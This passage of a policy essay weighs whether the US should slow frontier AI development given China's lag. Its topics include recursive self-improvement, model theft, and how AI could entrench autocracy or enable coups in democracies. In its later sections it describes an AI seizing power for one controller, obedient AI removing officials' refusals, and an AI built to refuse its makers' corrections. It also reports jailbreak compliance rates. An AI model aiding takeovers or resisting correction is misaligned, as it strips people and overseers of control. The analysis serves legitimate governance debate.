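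The second option leaves only 5 percent of compute for improving capabilities, although the group assumes that discoveries from safety research would improve them as much as another 5 percent would. If a laboratory now uses half of its compute for research, its progress would slow to about 45 percent of full speed, a little below what Chinese laboratories can manage without copying. After one year, the United States would still lead by two and a half months, but China would eventually overtake it. The group's members agree that strict limits would be right by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, for which their median estimates range from 2027 to 2030. Some think starting now would clearly be worthwhile, while others expect little or no benefit. The group would adjust the compute shares as evidence came in.

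### What could make slowing too risky?

Democracies seem able to slow AI development without losing too much of their lead, mainly because American laboratories have more compute and Chinese laboratories have to follow them. The next table shows how the gap changes if one of these conditions no longer holds.

| What happens | Gap with America at full speed | Gap with America at three-quarters speed |
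|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Export controls fail and Chinese laboratories double their compute | about 4 months | under 1 month |
| Three Chinese laboratories pool their compute | about 1.4 months | China overtakes |
| China steals the best American model | zero, then 4 months a year later | zero, then 2 months a year later |

The first failure is a serious possibility because large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips could more than double China's compute. Pacing and loose export controls are therefore a bad combination. Amodei seems to recognise this, since he supports three bills to tighten the controls.

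Pooling would take longer than the table suggests. If three Chinese laboratories merged while the United States was at three-quarters speed, they would need about 20 months to erase a seven-month gap. American laboratories could keep a small lead by returning to full speed, and they could pool their own compute if that wasn't enough. But Washington would have to notice in time. Barath Harithas of CSIS has warned that China could hide a major advance for a year or two, in which case most of the 20 months could pass before anyone responded.

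Theft is the hardest case to judge, because slowing down could make it more or less harmful. A slower laboratory takes longer to rebuild its lead after a theft, but it also has more time to improve its security before it builds something worth stealing. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the models that produced it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could have a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman if they slow their research while rushing to improve security.

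Anthropic gives security as one of its reasons for delaying its next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company also found and corrected more than 18,000 internal security problems. The number doesn't show how serious the problems were, but with that many to fix, Anthropic had a lot of work to do before it could rely on its lead.

### Why a seven-month lag could become a huge gap

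All these estimates assume that AI progress continues at a roughly constant speed. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, would make months a poor measure of the lead.

Suppose American progress doubles in speed every seven months because each generation of models is better at research. China goes through the same stages seven months later, so its lag in time never changes. But the gap in progress between the two countries is whatever American laboratories achieved in the latest seven months, and that grows much larger as they speed up. The last two columns of the table assume that Chinese laboratories also have less compute and need 1.9 times as long for each stage, as Parrack's estimate implies. The table gives gaps in months of progress at the original speed.

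| Months from now | Gap if China stays seven months behind | China's lag with less compute | Gap with less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 months | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 10 months | 17 |
| 14 | 28 | 14 months | 41 |
| 21 | 56 | 17 months | 90 |

After 21 months, a seven-month lag would mean a larger gap in capability than the one between today's models and the first ChatGPT. The compute advantage widens the gap further, because a laboratory that finishes each stage sooner also gets better AI researchers sooner. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, since AI researchers run on chips. If so, a ratio of 1.9 may be too low. These figures leave out copying, which would narrow the gap, though a follower that far behind might not have enough chips to copy everything it could see.

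The timing of a slowdown would matter too. If AI progress were eight times as fast, a six-week pause would give up almost a year of progress at the original speed, although China would still close the lag by only six weeks. The AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down late in the process, when AI is most dangerous and can also do the most useful safety research. But a president would find it hardest to slow down then, because the country would seem to be giving up so much.

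### Diminishing returns and stolen researchers

Self-improvement might not speed up. Each discovery could be harder to make than the last, and better AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability takes $f$ times as much work as the one before. Under the square-root rule, doubling the research workforce makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes $f/1.4$ times as long as the last.

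If $f$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent less time than the one before, and progress speeds up. If $f$ is 2, each takes about 40 percent longer, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the work. In that case, a seven-month lag would mean a smaller and smaller gap in capability, and China could become nearly as capable as the leader without ever catching up. The leader would also give up less progress by pacing.

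The AI Futures Project's earlier modelling fits the square-root rule quite well, since a thousandfold increase in researchers made progress only 25 times as fast, but it doesn't settle the value of $f$. The group's third option, requiring laboratories to use older models for research, partly avoids this question, because it would slow them a lot if self-improvement is strong and hardly at all if it is weak. People who disagree about self-improvement could therefore support the same requirement.

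Theft could undo even a very fast American acceleration. In the example above, stealing the best American model today would save China seven months of progress at the original speed. Stealing the best model 21 months from now would save it 56 months, or 90 if a lack of compute had held China back. China would also get the AI system that was doing the research, so its own research would immediately speed up. The United States would then depend on its larger stock of chips to stay ahead. A country that lets AI improve itself before securing its laboratories could give its rival most of the benefit.

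### Is AI already improving itself?

By the end of November 2026, AI was doing a large share of the work in some laboratories but not running the whole process. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legal limits on full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon.

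These claims come from companies that sell AI, and their measures are indirect. A company could have AI write nearly all of its code and still spend most of its time deciding what to try and waiting for results. If human decisions or a shortage of chips limit research, much faster coding may speed it up only slightly. Amodei's claim that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer is more relevant, but he doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff.

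China's lag is only a weak test of this. It was six to seven months in November, close to its long-run average, so American laboratories have not obviously pulled away. But the example above shows that the lag can stay steady even when progress is accelerating rapidly. The difference in scores is more informative. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points in late November, whereas Kimi K3 had been close to the top in July. This doesn't establish that the United States has started to benefit from a loop that China lacks, because there are other possible explanations, including the change in the index's method and China's shortage of chips.

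### How long should a new model wait?

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before each much more capable model can be used to help develop the next one. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

The length of the wait determines whether American laboratories keep better research tools than Chinese ones. If China's best models are seven months behind, a 90-day wait would leave American researchers with tools about four months ahead. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would remove that advantage, because it is at least as long as the lag. American laboratories would then have to rely on their extra compute to stay ahead.

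Under the nine-month rule, companies could also sell a new model to the public long before they could use it in their own research. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because society would get earlier warning of what AI can do. But a Chinese laboratory with a disguised account could use the newest American model for AI research while the company that made it still had to wait. A long wait would therefore require much better control over who uses American models, or a similar rule in China.

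## Would an authoritarian lead in AI threaten democracies elsewhere?

How much democracies should give up to keep their lead depends on what would happen if they lost it. A better Chinese model would threaten democracy in another country only if the Chinese government used AI to coerce that country, make it dependent on China or help its leaders rule without their citizens' consent.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

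Anthropic stated this fear most fully in its *2028* paper, which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China has no models comparable to the best of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies sell AI to only a few autocracies, and the American lead deters aggression.

In the other future, Washington has left the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China's government and companies adopt them faster than their American counterparts. Chinese military hackers have broken into essential infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across the developing world, which gives Beijing influence there.

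China never takes the lead in the second scenario, although Anthropic writes in the paper's introduction that it might. In the scenario, China trails by a few months, which is close to its real lag at the end of 2026. Anthropic is therefore mostly warning about what could happen if today's gap persisted while AI became far more powerful.

The company doesn't explain why democracies would need 12 to 24 months. It presents the figure as the lead the United States could achieve by closing the loopholes. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, gave a similar estimate in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. He put the current lead at six to nine months and thought it would be about 18 months without distillation.

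All of Anthropic's policy requests would also help its business. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, action against distillation protects its product, and government support for exporting American AI would bring it customers. Other technology companies have given similar warnings. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement addressed to President Trump with the words "America Must Win the AI War". The companies could still be right, but their warnings need independent evidence.

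### What China would need

The table separates the ways in which Chinese AI could harm a democracy abroad. The estimates of the lead required are judgements.

| Route | What China would need | Lead required in AI models | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coercion | Weapons that other countries can't counter | Perhaps years, or less if AI progress becomes very fast | Military purchases of AI, but no decisive weapon |
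| Cyber coercion | A model that finds software flaws faster than defenders fix them | Months | Many break-ins, but no government has fallen |
| Economic dependence | Cheap AI and control over its supply | None | Wide use of Chinese models |
| Surveillance exports | Cameras, facial recognition and linked databases | None | Many interested governments, but uncertain effects |
| Influence on elections | Persuasive AI and a way to reach voters | None | Research suggesting that AI is persuasive |
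| Technical standards | A large share of the world market | None | Little sign that standards change how governments rule |

Only military and cyber coercion clearly depend on who is ahead. A longer American lead would do much less about the other dangers.

### Could a lead become a decisive advantage?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the argument that AI would provide one by taking over most work, including research, and that the resulting wealth and technology would produce overwhelming military power.

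Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to a country using an AI lead to dominate others, because its rivals could still destroy its cities. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could overcome this obstacle. For example, better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, and the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors.

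Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a lead in AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and silos at once, then shoot down any missiles that survived. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the other side can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can add interceptors. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mostly by replacing engineers and office staff.

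His numbers don't quite support his conclusion. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts.

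The leader would also need time to build its weapons. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making research on detecting submarines ten times faster. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary research. But the leader would have only seven months to turn its discoveries into working satellites and underwater drones before its rival could make them too. Manufacturing capacity might then matter more than having better AI models, which would favour China.

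Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, argued that even a first strike that destroyed 95 percent of a nuclear arsenal would leave the stakes unchanged. Out of 600 warheads, 30 would survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A lead might not last long either. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a commentary pointing out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

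A lead of months therefore looks unlikely to bring world domination, unless AI progress becomes so fast that a rival has no time to respond. But most democracies have no nuclear weapons, and China could threaten them with much less. To take Taiwan, for instance, it would only have to convince Washington that defending the island wasn't worth the losses, rather than disarm the United States. Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A modest lead in such weapons could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

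### Cyberattacks

Even a short lead could be useful in cyber operations. If only one country's model can find a flaw in widely used software, that country can exploit the flaw until someone else discovers it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Claude Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, is less worried. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that China's rules on reporting software flaws are ambiguous, so a laboratory might not have to tell the government what its model found. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and says many of the systems Mythos tested at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were fairly secure.

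The wording of the rules is not very reassuring, because Beijing can pressure a company regardless of it. Ding's point about defence is stronger, though hospitals and water companies usually fix their software much more slowly than Mozilla does.

Ending a democracy would also take much more than breaking into its networks. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already hacks major companies and government agencies, and the democracies it targets still hold elections. To control a government through hacking, Beijing would have to threaten damage the country couldn't quickly repair, and risk retaliation.

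### Dependence, surveillance and elections

Chinese companies can win customers without the best models. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. But Beijing can't switch off a model that someone has downloaded, and users can change it. The American company Perplexity, for example, offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 without the censorship.

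A country whose ministries and hospitals relied on Chinese-run data centres would be more vulnerable. China has exploited other countries' economic dependence before. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals in retaliation for American technology controls, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. The restrictions seriously threatened foreign manufacturers, but China imposed them in a trade dispute and didn't need advanced AI to do so.

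Surveillance exports could harm democracy more directly. In a 2026 commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues say that Myanmar's military rulers are interested in Chinese-style systems, as are governments in Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. China spent decades building its own system on top of a large network of police and local officials. Governments without such a network can now buy many parts of a surveillance system ready-made.

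Carrozza and colleagues think this is most dangerous in countries that are already becoming less democratic. Once a government has connected facial recognition to its national identity database, later governments may find the system hard to remove.

A two-year American lead wouldn't take these products off the market, because they don't need frontier models. Their effect on democracy is harder to judge. Carrozza and colleagues describe the demand but don't measure whether the products make buyers more repressive. Governments that already want more control are probably more likely to buy them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI in general makes authoritarian practices cheaper and extends their reach, including in democracies, but doesn't create them.

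AI could plausibly also help foreign governments interfere in elections, though Anthropic's paper doesn't discuss this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) claims that AI can be more persuasive than human experts. But a foreign government would still have to reach voters, and domestic campaigns could use persuasive AI too. Controlling a popular app would probably help a foreign government more than having a slightly better model.

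### Who sets the standards?

Anthropic expects the countries that lead in AI to shape the rules and norms for its use. Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that China can spread authoritarianism by exporting internet infrastructure. Many Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran. Yoo and Mueller see no reason why Chinese technology should be better at spreading authoritarianism.

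The comparison is a good one, except that technical standards probably won't make a government want to repress its citizens. They could still make repression easier for one that already wants to, for instance by making it simple to connect cameras, phones and payment records.

### Does the best model make a country more powerful?

Bauschard argues against Amodei that a better model isn't enough for military domination. A country that wants AI-guided drones also needs minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained military units. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey its government.

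Amodei has a reasonable answer to the second complaint. He treats loss of control and military domination as alternative dangers, so he doesn't have to believe both will happen.

Bauschard is right that industry matters, but this could make the Chinese threat worse. If China and the United States had equally good models, China might be able to use them to build more weapons. Amodei made this argument in January 2025, in a post that Ding quotes. Alliances, however, help the democracies. China is short of chips partly because the United States persuaded allies such as the Netherlands to restrict their exports too.

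Ding doubts that China would use its models so effectively. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces share technology and staff with civilian industry less efficiently than America's do. He also rejects Anthropic's claim that governments can field new military AI in "weeks, not years". Electricity took decades to transform armies, and did so mostly by improving communications, transport and logistics.

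Even AI companies need time to adjust to using AI. When a small team at OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product, the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that an army unable to absorb AI is like someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

Anthropic based its estimate of weeks on the war in Ukraine, where developers and soldiers have been improving drones during the fighting. An army that already has thousands of suitable drones might well update their software that quickly, but one that still has to buy the drones and train their operators can't. So how fast China could exploit a lead would depend on what its armed forces had already built.

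### Could the race be more dangerous than losing it?

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence is dangerous because the United States might lose anyway, the race might start a war, or both countries might neglect safety and lose control of AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival that cared about survival would have good reason to stop the leader from getting it.

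Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a prisoner's dilemma to represent the usual case for racing. The numbers are only each side's ranking of the outcomes, with America's payoff listed first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

With these payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The two philosophers think the payoff of 4 is too high, because racing is dangerous for the winner too and might not bring domination. If that payoff were below 3, each country's best choice would be to do whatever the other did.

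In that case, it matters whether China is racing, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But China has too few chips to race very hard, so its behaviour now is weak evidence of what it would do with more.

Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead makes AI safer because the leader can use some of it for safety research. Anthropic thinks a close race would encourage both the United States and China to cut corners. It is especially worried about Chinese laboratories. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared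 with 8 percent for American models.

Rendall and colleagues reply that Washington might not spend its lead on safety, and that Beijing might not wait while the lead grew. Pruet and colleagues suggest that the second risk depends on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. The weaker country has little reason to attack if they arrive gradually, but a much stronger reason to strike first if they arrive suddenly and bring a decisive advantage. This is awkward for Anthropic, because faster AI progress makes a 24-month lead more valuable but also more threatening to Beijing.

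### Would automated repression keep dictators in power?

Dictators need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In October 1989, East German security forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Anthropic fears that AI could remove this limit on authoritarian rule by replacing human enforcers.

AI is much closer to replacing informers than soldiers. It can already monitor camera footage, read messages and pick out suspects, but people still have to make the arrests. Carrozza and colleagues emphasise that the Chinese system still relies on local officials, police and neighbourhood committees.

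A regime might not have to replace all its enforcers, though. If AI identified the organisers of a protest early enough, soldiers might never face a crowd they were unwilling to shoot. The ruler could then manage with a smaller force and pay it well. But he would depend more on the people who ran the AI, who could turn it against him.

The PRIO commentary argues that AI doesn't systematically favour autocracies. Recorded protests in China have continued to rise despite extensive surveillance. In 2022, demonstrations against Covid lockdowns spread across the country, and some protesters openly criticised the national leadership. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that surveillance may even encourage protest by reducing trust in the government.

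These protests show that China's government doesn't have total control, but surveillance may have prevented many more, as the commentary acknowledges. The *AI-tocracy* study of Chinese police contracts found that buying facial-recognition technology reduced later unrest. Many of the protests concern unpaid wages, land or pollution, which needn't threaten the party's rule. We also can't tell from past protests how well a government could control people with much more capable AI.

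*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, the opposite of Anthropic's prediction. Such states rely on threats, which may not work on an autonomous AI system. If AI also takes people's jobs, the state will have more angry citizens. Democracies would face both problems too, but their voters can remove an unpopular government.

China can automate more of its repression without leading in AI. A model seven months behind the frontier can read messages and recognise faces almost as well as the best one. Chip controls might limit surveillance more than a democratic lead in models would, because monitoring more than a billion people takes a lot of compute. If the technology keeps dictators in power, fewer of their countries will become democracies, and elected leaders elsewhere who want to stay in office will be able to buy a system that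 has already worked.

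## Could democracy fail inside the country that leads?

An American lead in AI would protect democracy only if the United States stayed democratic. Some researchers think advanced AI could end democracy in whichever country builds it. This could happen slowly, as governments stop depending on their citizens' work and military service, or quickly, if a few people control AI systems that nobody else can resist.

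### Why elites agreed to share power

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, thinks democracy will probably decline over the next few centuries. He first points out that states have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Other trends have lasted two centuries or so and then reversed, including democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

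This comparison is weak by itself because it leaves out how many two-century-old trends ended and how many, like Christianity, continued.

Garfinkel's main argument is about why democracy spread. It builds on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about elites, the people who hold most of a country's wealth and power. If elites let everyone vote, poorer voters may tax them or take their property. If they refuse, they risk strikes, riots and revolution. Let $D$ be what elites expect to lose under democracy, and $R$ what they expect to lose by refusing it. They accept democracy when

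$$D < R$$

In a farming economy, elites had a lot to lose because a new government could divide their land among the people who worked it. Industrialisation reduced $D$. Splitting up a car factory would disrupt production, and its owners could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Owners also benefited from public schools because they needed educated workers. Meanwhile, $R$ grew. Workers lived close together in cities, where they could organise, and governments relied on them to fill mass armies.

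Garfinkel expects full automation to reverse both changes.

| | Farming economy | Industrial economy | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistributing elite wealth | Simple, as land is easy to divide | Disruptive, as factories are hard to divide | Simple, as production doesn't depend on who gets the income |
| What elites gain from public education | Little | Skilled workers | Nothing |
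| Effect of a strike | Limited | Expensive | None |
| Who fights for the state | Usually smaller armies | Mass armies of citizens | Machines |
| Putting down protests | Easier, as people are scattered | Harder, as crowds gather in cities | Easier, as machines do the policing |

Most people would live on welfare payments, so they would have good reason to vote for more redistribution. That would give elites more to lose from democracy, and they would have little to fear from ending it.

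### Can democracy outlast its causes?

Scholars disagree about why democracy spread. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the competing explanations in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason. Countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had about 15 guns per 100 people, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. War may have mattered more, because governments that needed large armies offered people the vote in return for fighting. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of major wars.

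Gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, though, because unarmed crowds and strikers can frighten a government. Von Knebel also reports that Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform, wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

Garfinkel's prediction may not depend much on which explanation is right, because automation would reduce the need for soldiers and educated workers and also the fear of strikes. Von Knebel finds that automation also threatens the advantages that have helped democracies survive. One study he cites found that income per person rises by about 20 percent after a country becomes democratic. But he sees no clear reason why democracies would remain more innovative once AI did most of the innovating.

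However, he deliberately focused on causes that automation was likely to affect and largely set aside others, such as having democratic neighbours or past experience of political pluralism. So it is less surprising that automation threatens all the causes he examined.

A stronger objection is that keeping democracy is different from introducing it. To abolish an established democracy, elites would have to overcome courts, parties, officials and voters. If $K$ is the cost of doing that, they would gain from ending democracy only when

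$$D > R + K$$

Even if $R$ fell to zero, democracy would survive as long as $K$ was larger than $D$. Two precedents are encouraging, although both democracies still needed their workers. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a democracy. Norway was already democratic when it found oil and has remained so, whereas the Gulf monarchies have used oil money to provide public services without giving up power.

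The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* argues that $K$ could fall too. It describes a "protective belt" of civil society, political parties and the rule of law, but says these institutions get much of their strength from people's ability to refuse to cooperate. A union can pressure a government because its members can stop work, and a court can because officials carry out its rulings. If AI replaced those workers and officials, the institutions might still exist but have much less power.

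While voters still controlled the government, they could give everyone a share of the income from AI, because redistribution would do little economic damage in an automated economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that democracy could fail without anyone plotting against it. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens. Each company or agency that replaced people would simply be trying to keep up with its competitors.

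Waiting for clear signs of trouble would be risky. According to research that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that start becoming more autocratic avoid a complete breakdown. Economic development makes the process less likely to start, but doesn't help to stop it once it has started. A rich country could therefore seem safe until its decline had already begun.

### How a small group could take power quickly

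Democracy might end much sooner if one group controlled a superintelligence. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first one and the project's head decides to seize power. The president orders the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence defeats the army. Congress demands that DARPA hand over control but cannot enforce the demand. From then on, democracy would continue only if the person controlling the superintelligence allowed it.

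Dickens thinks this is likely whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system. Making the AI reliably follow instructions wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also follow the instructions of whoever wanted to take over.

Katzke and Futerman use this danger as another argument against racing China, since winning could end the democracy that America was racing to protect. If superintelligence gave a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, it would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over everyone else at home, making a coup much more likely to succeed.

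That depends on what kind of advantage the AI provides. Missile interceptors and submarine-hunting drones might disarm China, but they wouldn't help a president defy the Supreme Court. AI that could take over computer networks or command an army of robots would help with both. So the argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be good at almost everything, as most supporters of a race do.

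Anthropic's fear that AI could replace a dictator's human enforcers applies to elected leaders too. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who co-wrote a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, told Selcuk Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers have a duty to disobey illegal commands, and that officials can question or slow a dubious surveillance programme. AI systems built for complete obedience would not refuse, question or delay such orders.

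A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a plot needs $n$ people, and each has an independent chance $q$ of refusing or exposing it. The chance that everyone goes along with it is

$$P = (1-q)^n$$

With 100 people and a 5 percent chance for each, $P$ is about 0.6 percent. If obedient AI did 90 of the jobs, $P$ would rise to about 60 percent. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. But the example suggests that a leader could make a plot much easier without replacing everyone.

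The plotter could run a government or a company. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought, considers how fewer than 25 people might come to control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys the people controlling it. Heads of government account for most of the danger in the post's estimate. The likeliest ways for one to take control are for a democratic leader to team up with a top AI company, or for an autocrat's country to pull ahead of its democratic rivals in AI. A company's leader would find it harder to act alone, because the government could notice the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

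Davidson is less confident that outsiders would notice. New data centres are easy to see, but a company could make its AI much better by improving its software. If AI systems were doing the research, this could happen very quickly while only a few hundred or a few thousand people had access to the best models.

### Would anyone have complete control?

In Dickens's example, one person alone controls the most powerful AI. Readers of *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* gave several reasons to doubt this. The most convincing is that many organisations are developing AI at once. If the head of one laboratory tried to seize power, the government could use a rival's models to resist. This protection would be much weaker if AI had started to improve itself rapidly, because even a short lead could then mean a huge gap in capability.

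Readers also pointed out that military strength doesn't guarantee political control. The United States had far more powerful armed forces than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't create stable governments there. Someone seizing power at home would have an easier task, since the police and tax offices would already exist. But that person would still need police and tax officials to keep working, at least until AI could do their jobs.

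Democracy's survival in the nuclear age is weak evidence that it would survive superintelligence. Nuclear weapons gave a few leaders enormous destructive power without turning democracies into dictatorships. But AI could also help leaders arrest judges, collect taxes and read everyone's messages, and nuclear weapons are no use for any of these.

Data centres also depend on the country for electricity and staff. This would help a president stop a rogue company, because the government could cut off its electricity, but it would be much less useful against a president who was part of the plot.

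Dickens accepts that democracy could survive if AI improved slowly, many people controlled it at every stage, and each new model was too weak to overpower all the copies of the previous one. He doubts this will happen. The best models need expensive computers to run, and companies have strong commercial reasons not to give them away. Distributing powerful models widely would also make them easier to misuse.

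His other route to survival is a superintelligence that protects democracy by refusing orders that would violate people's rights. It would have to keep refusing even if its makers tried to change it, so nobody could correct a mistake in its design. He also worries that an AI built to preserve today's democracy might prevent people from ever adopting something better.

These problems seem less serious if the AI protects the lawful process for making changes instead of a fixed set of rules. It could refuse a president's order to cancel an election but accept a constitutional amendment. Katzke and Futerman similarly want AI to follow constitutional principles that take precedence over its operators' instructions. But whoever trains the AI to do this could secretly make it loyal to themselves instead. Outside inspectors would have to check the training before the AI became powerful enough to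 resist them.

### Six systems that governments already use

Governments can weaken democratic safeguards with AI that is nowhere near superintelligent. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez traced six systems from the original idea through testing to everyday use. They used public sources such as audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism. The table uses their regime classes, which are based on V-Dem's classification.

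| System | Where | Regime class | What it does | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | liberal democracy | Tracks cars by their number plates | Informal data sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain | electoral democracy | Look for suspects in public places | Police have wide discretion, and no specific law regulates the vans |
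| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | liberal democracy | Looks for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city shut it down |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | electoral democracy | Identifies suspected militants as targets | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | closed autocracy | Combines police data on residents | It explicitly targets Uyghurs and helps officials choose whom to detain |
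| Sfera | Moscow | electoral autocracy | Recognises faces in the metro | Police had used it to detain 141 people for joining protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found no clear difference between democracies and autocracies in the features that enable authoritarian practices, though they had expected a large one. Systems in both combined large amounts of data, operated under weak rules or had safeguards that users could ignore. Israel's army says its analysts check that each target meets the legal criteria, but this is hard to do in 20 seconds per target. American police must give a reason when they search Flock's database, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use.

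The technology didn't have to be very advanced either. Xinjiang's cameras use sophisticated image recognition, but the system uses simple rules to mark people for detention.

The study doesn't show that democracies use AI as badly as autocracies do. It examined features that make abuse easier and left those that prevent it for later research. The consequences were also very different. Xinjiang's system helped the government carry out mass detentions, while Amsterdam audited its fraud detector, SlimmeCheck, for bias, found that it performed worse than the existing method and abandoned it. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Six cases, chosen partly because enough information about them was available in English, can't show how often democracies correct such mistakes.

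Dividing control protects democracy only if the people who share it can check each other, which is difficult with Flock. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and the data belongs to the customers who install them, including local businesses and residents' associations. This prevents any single official from using the whole network to seize power, but it also means that no single official can shut it down. Responsibility is so scattered that people who misuse the system are hard to hold to account.

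### Does competing with China require more central control?

A government worried about China might want to merge its AI laboratories and reduce oversight. This could speed up research, but it would remove the rival laboratories that could resist a takeover. In AI 2027, for instance, the president's staff plan to give one company half of the world's AI compute. Katzke and Futerman add that a government in a race would probably develop superintelligence in secret, without the public debate needed to decide how to control it.

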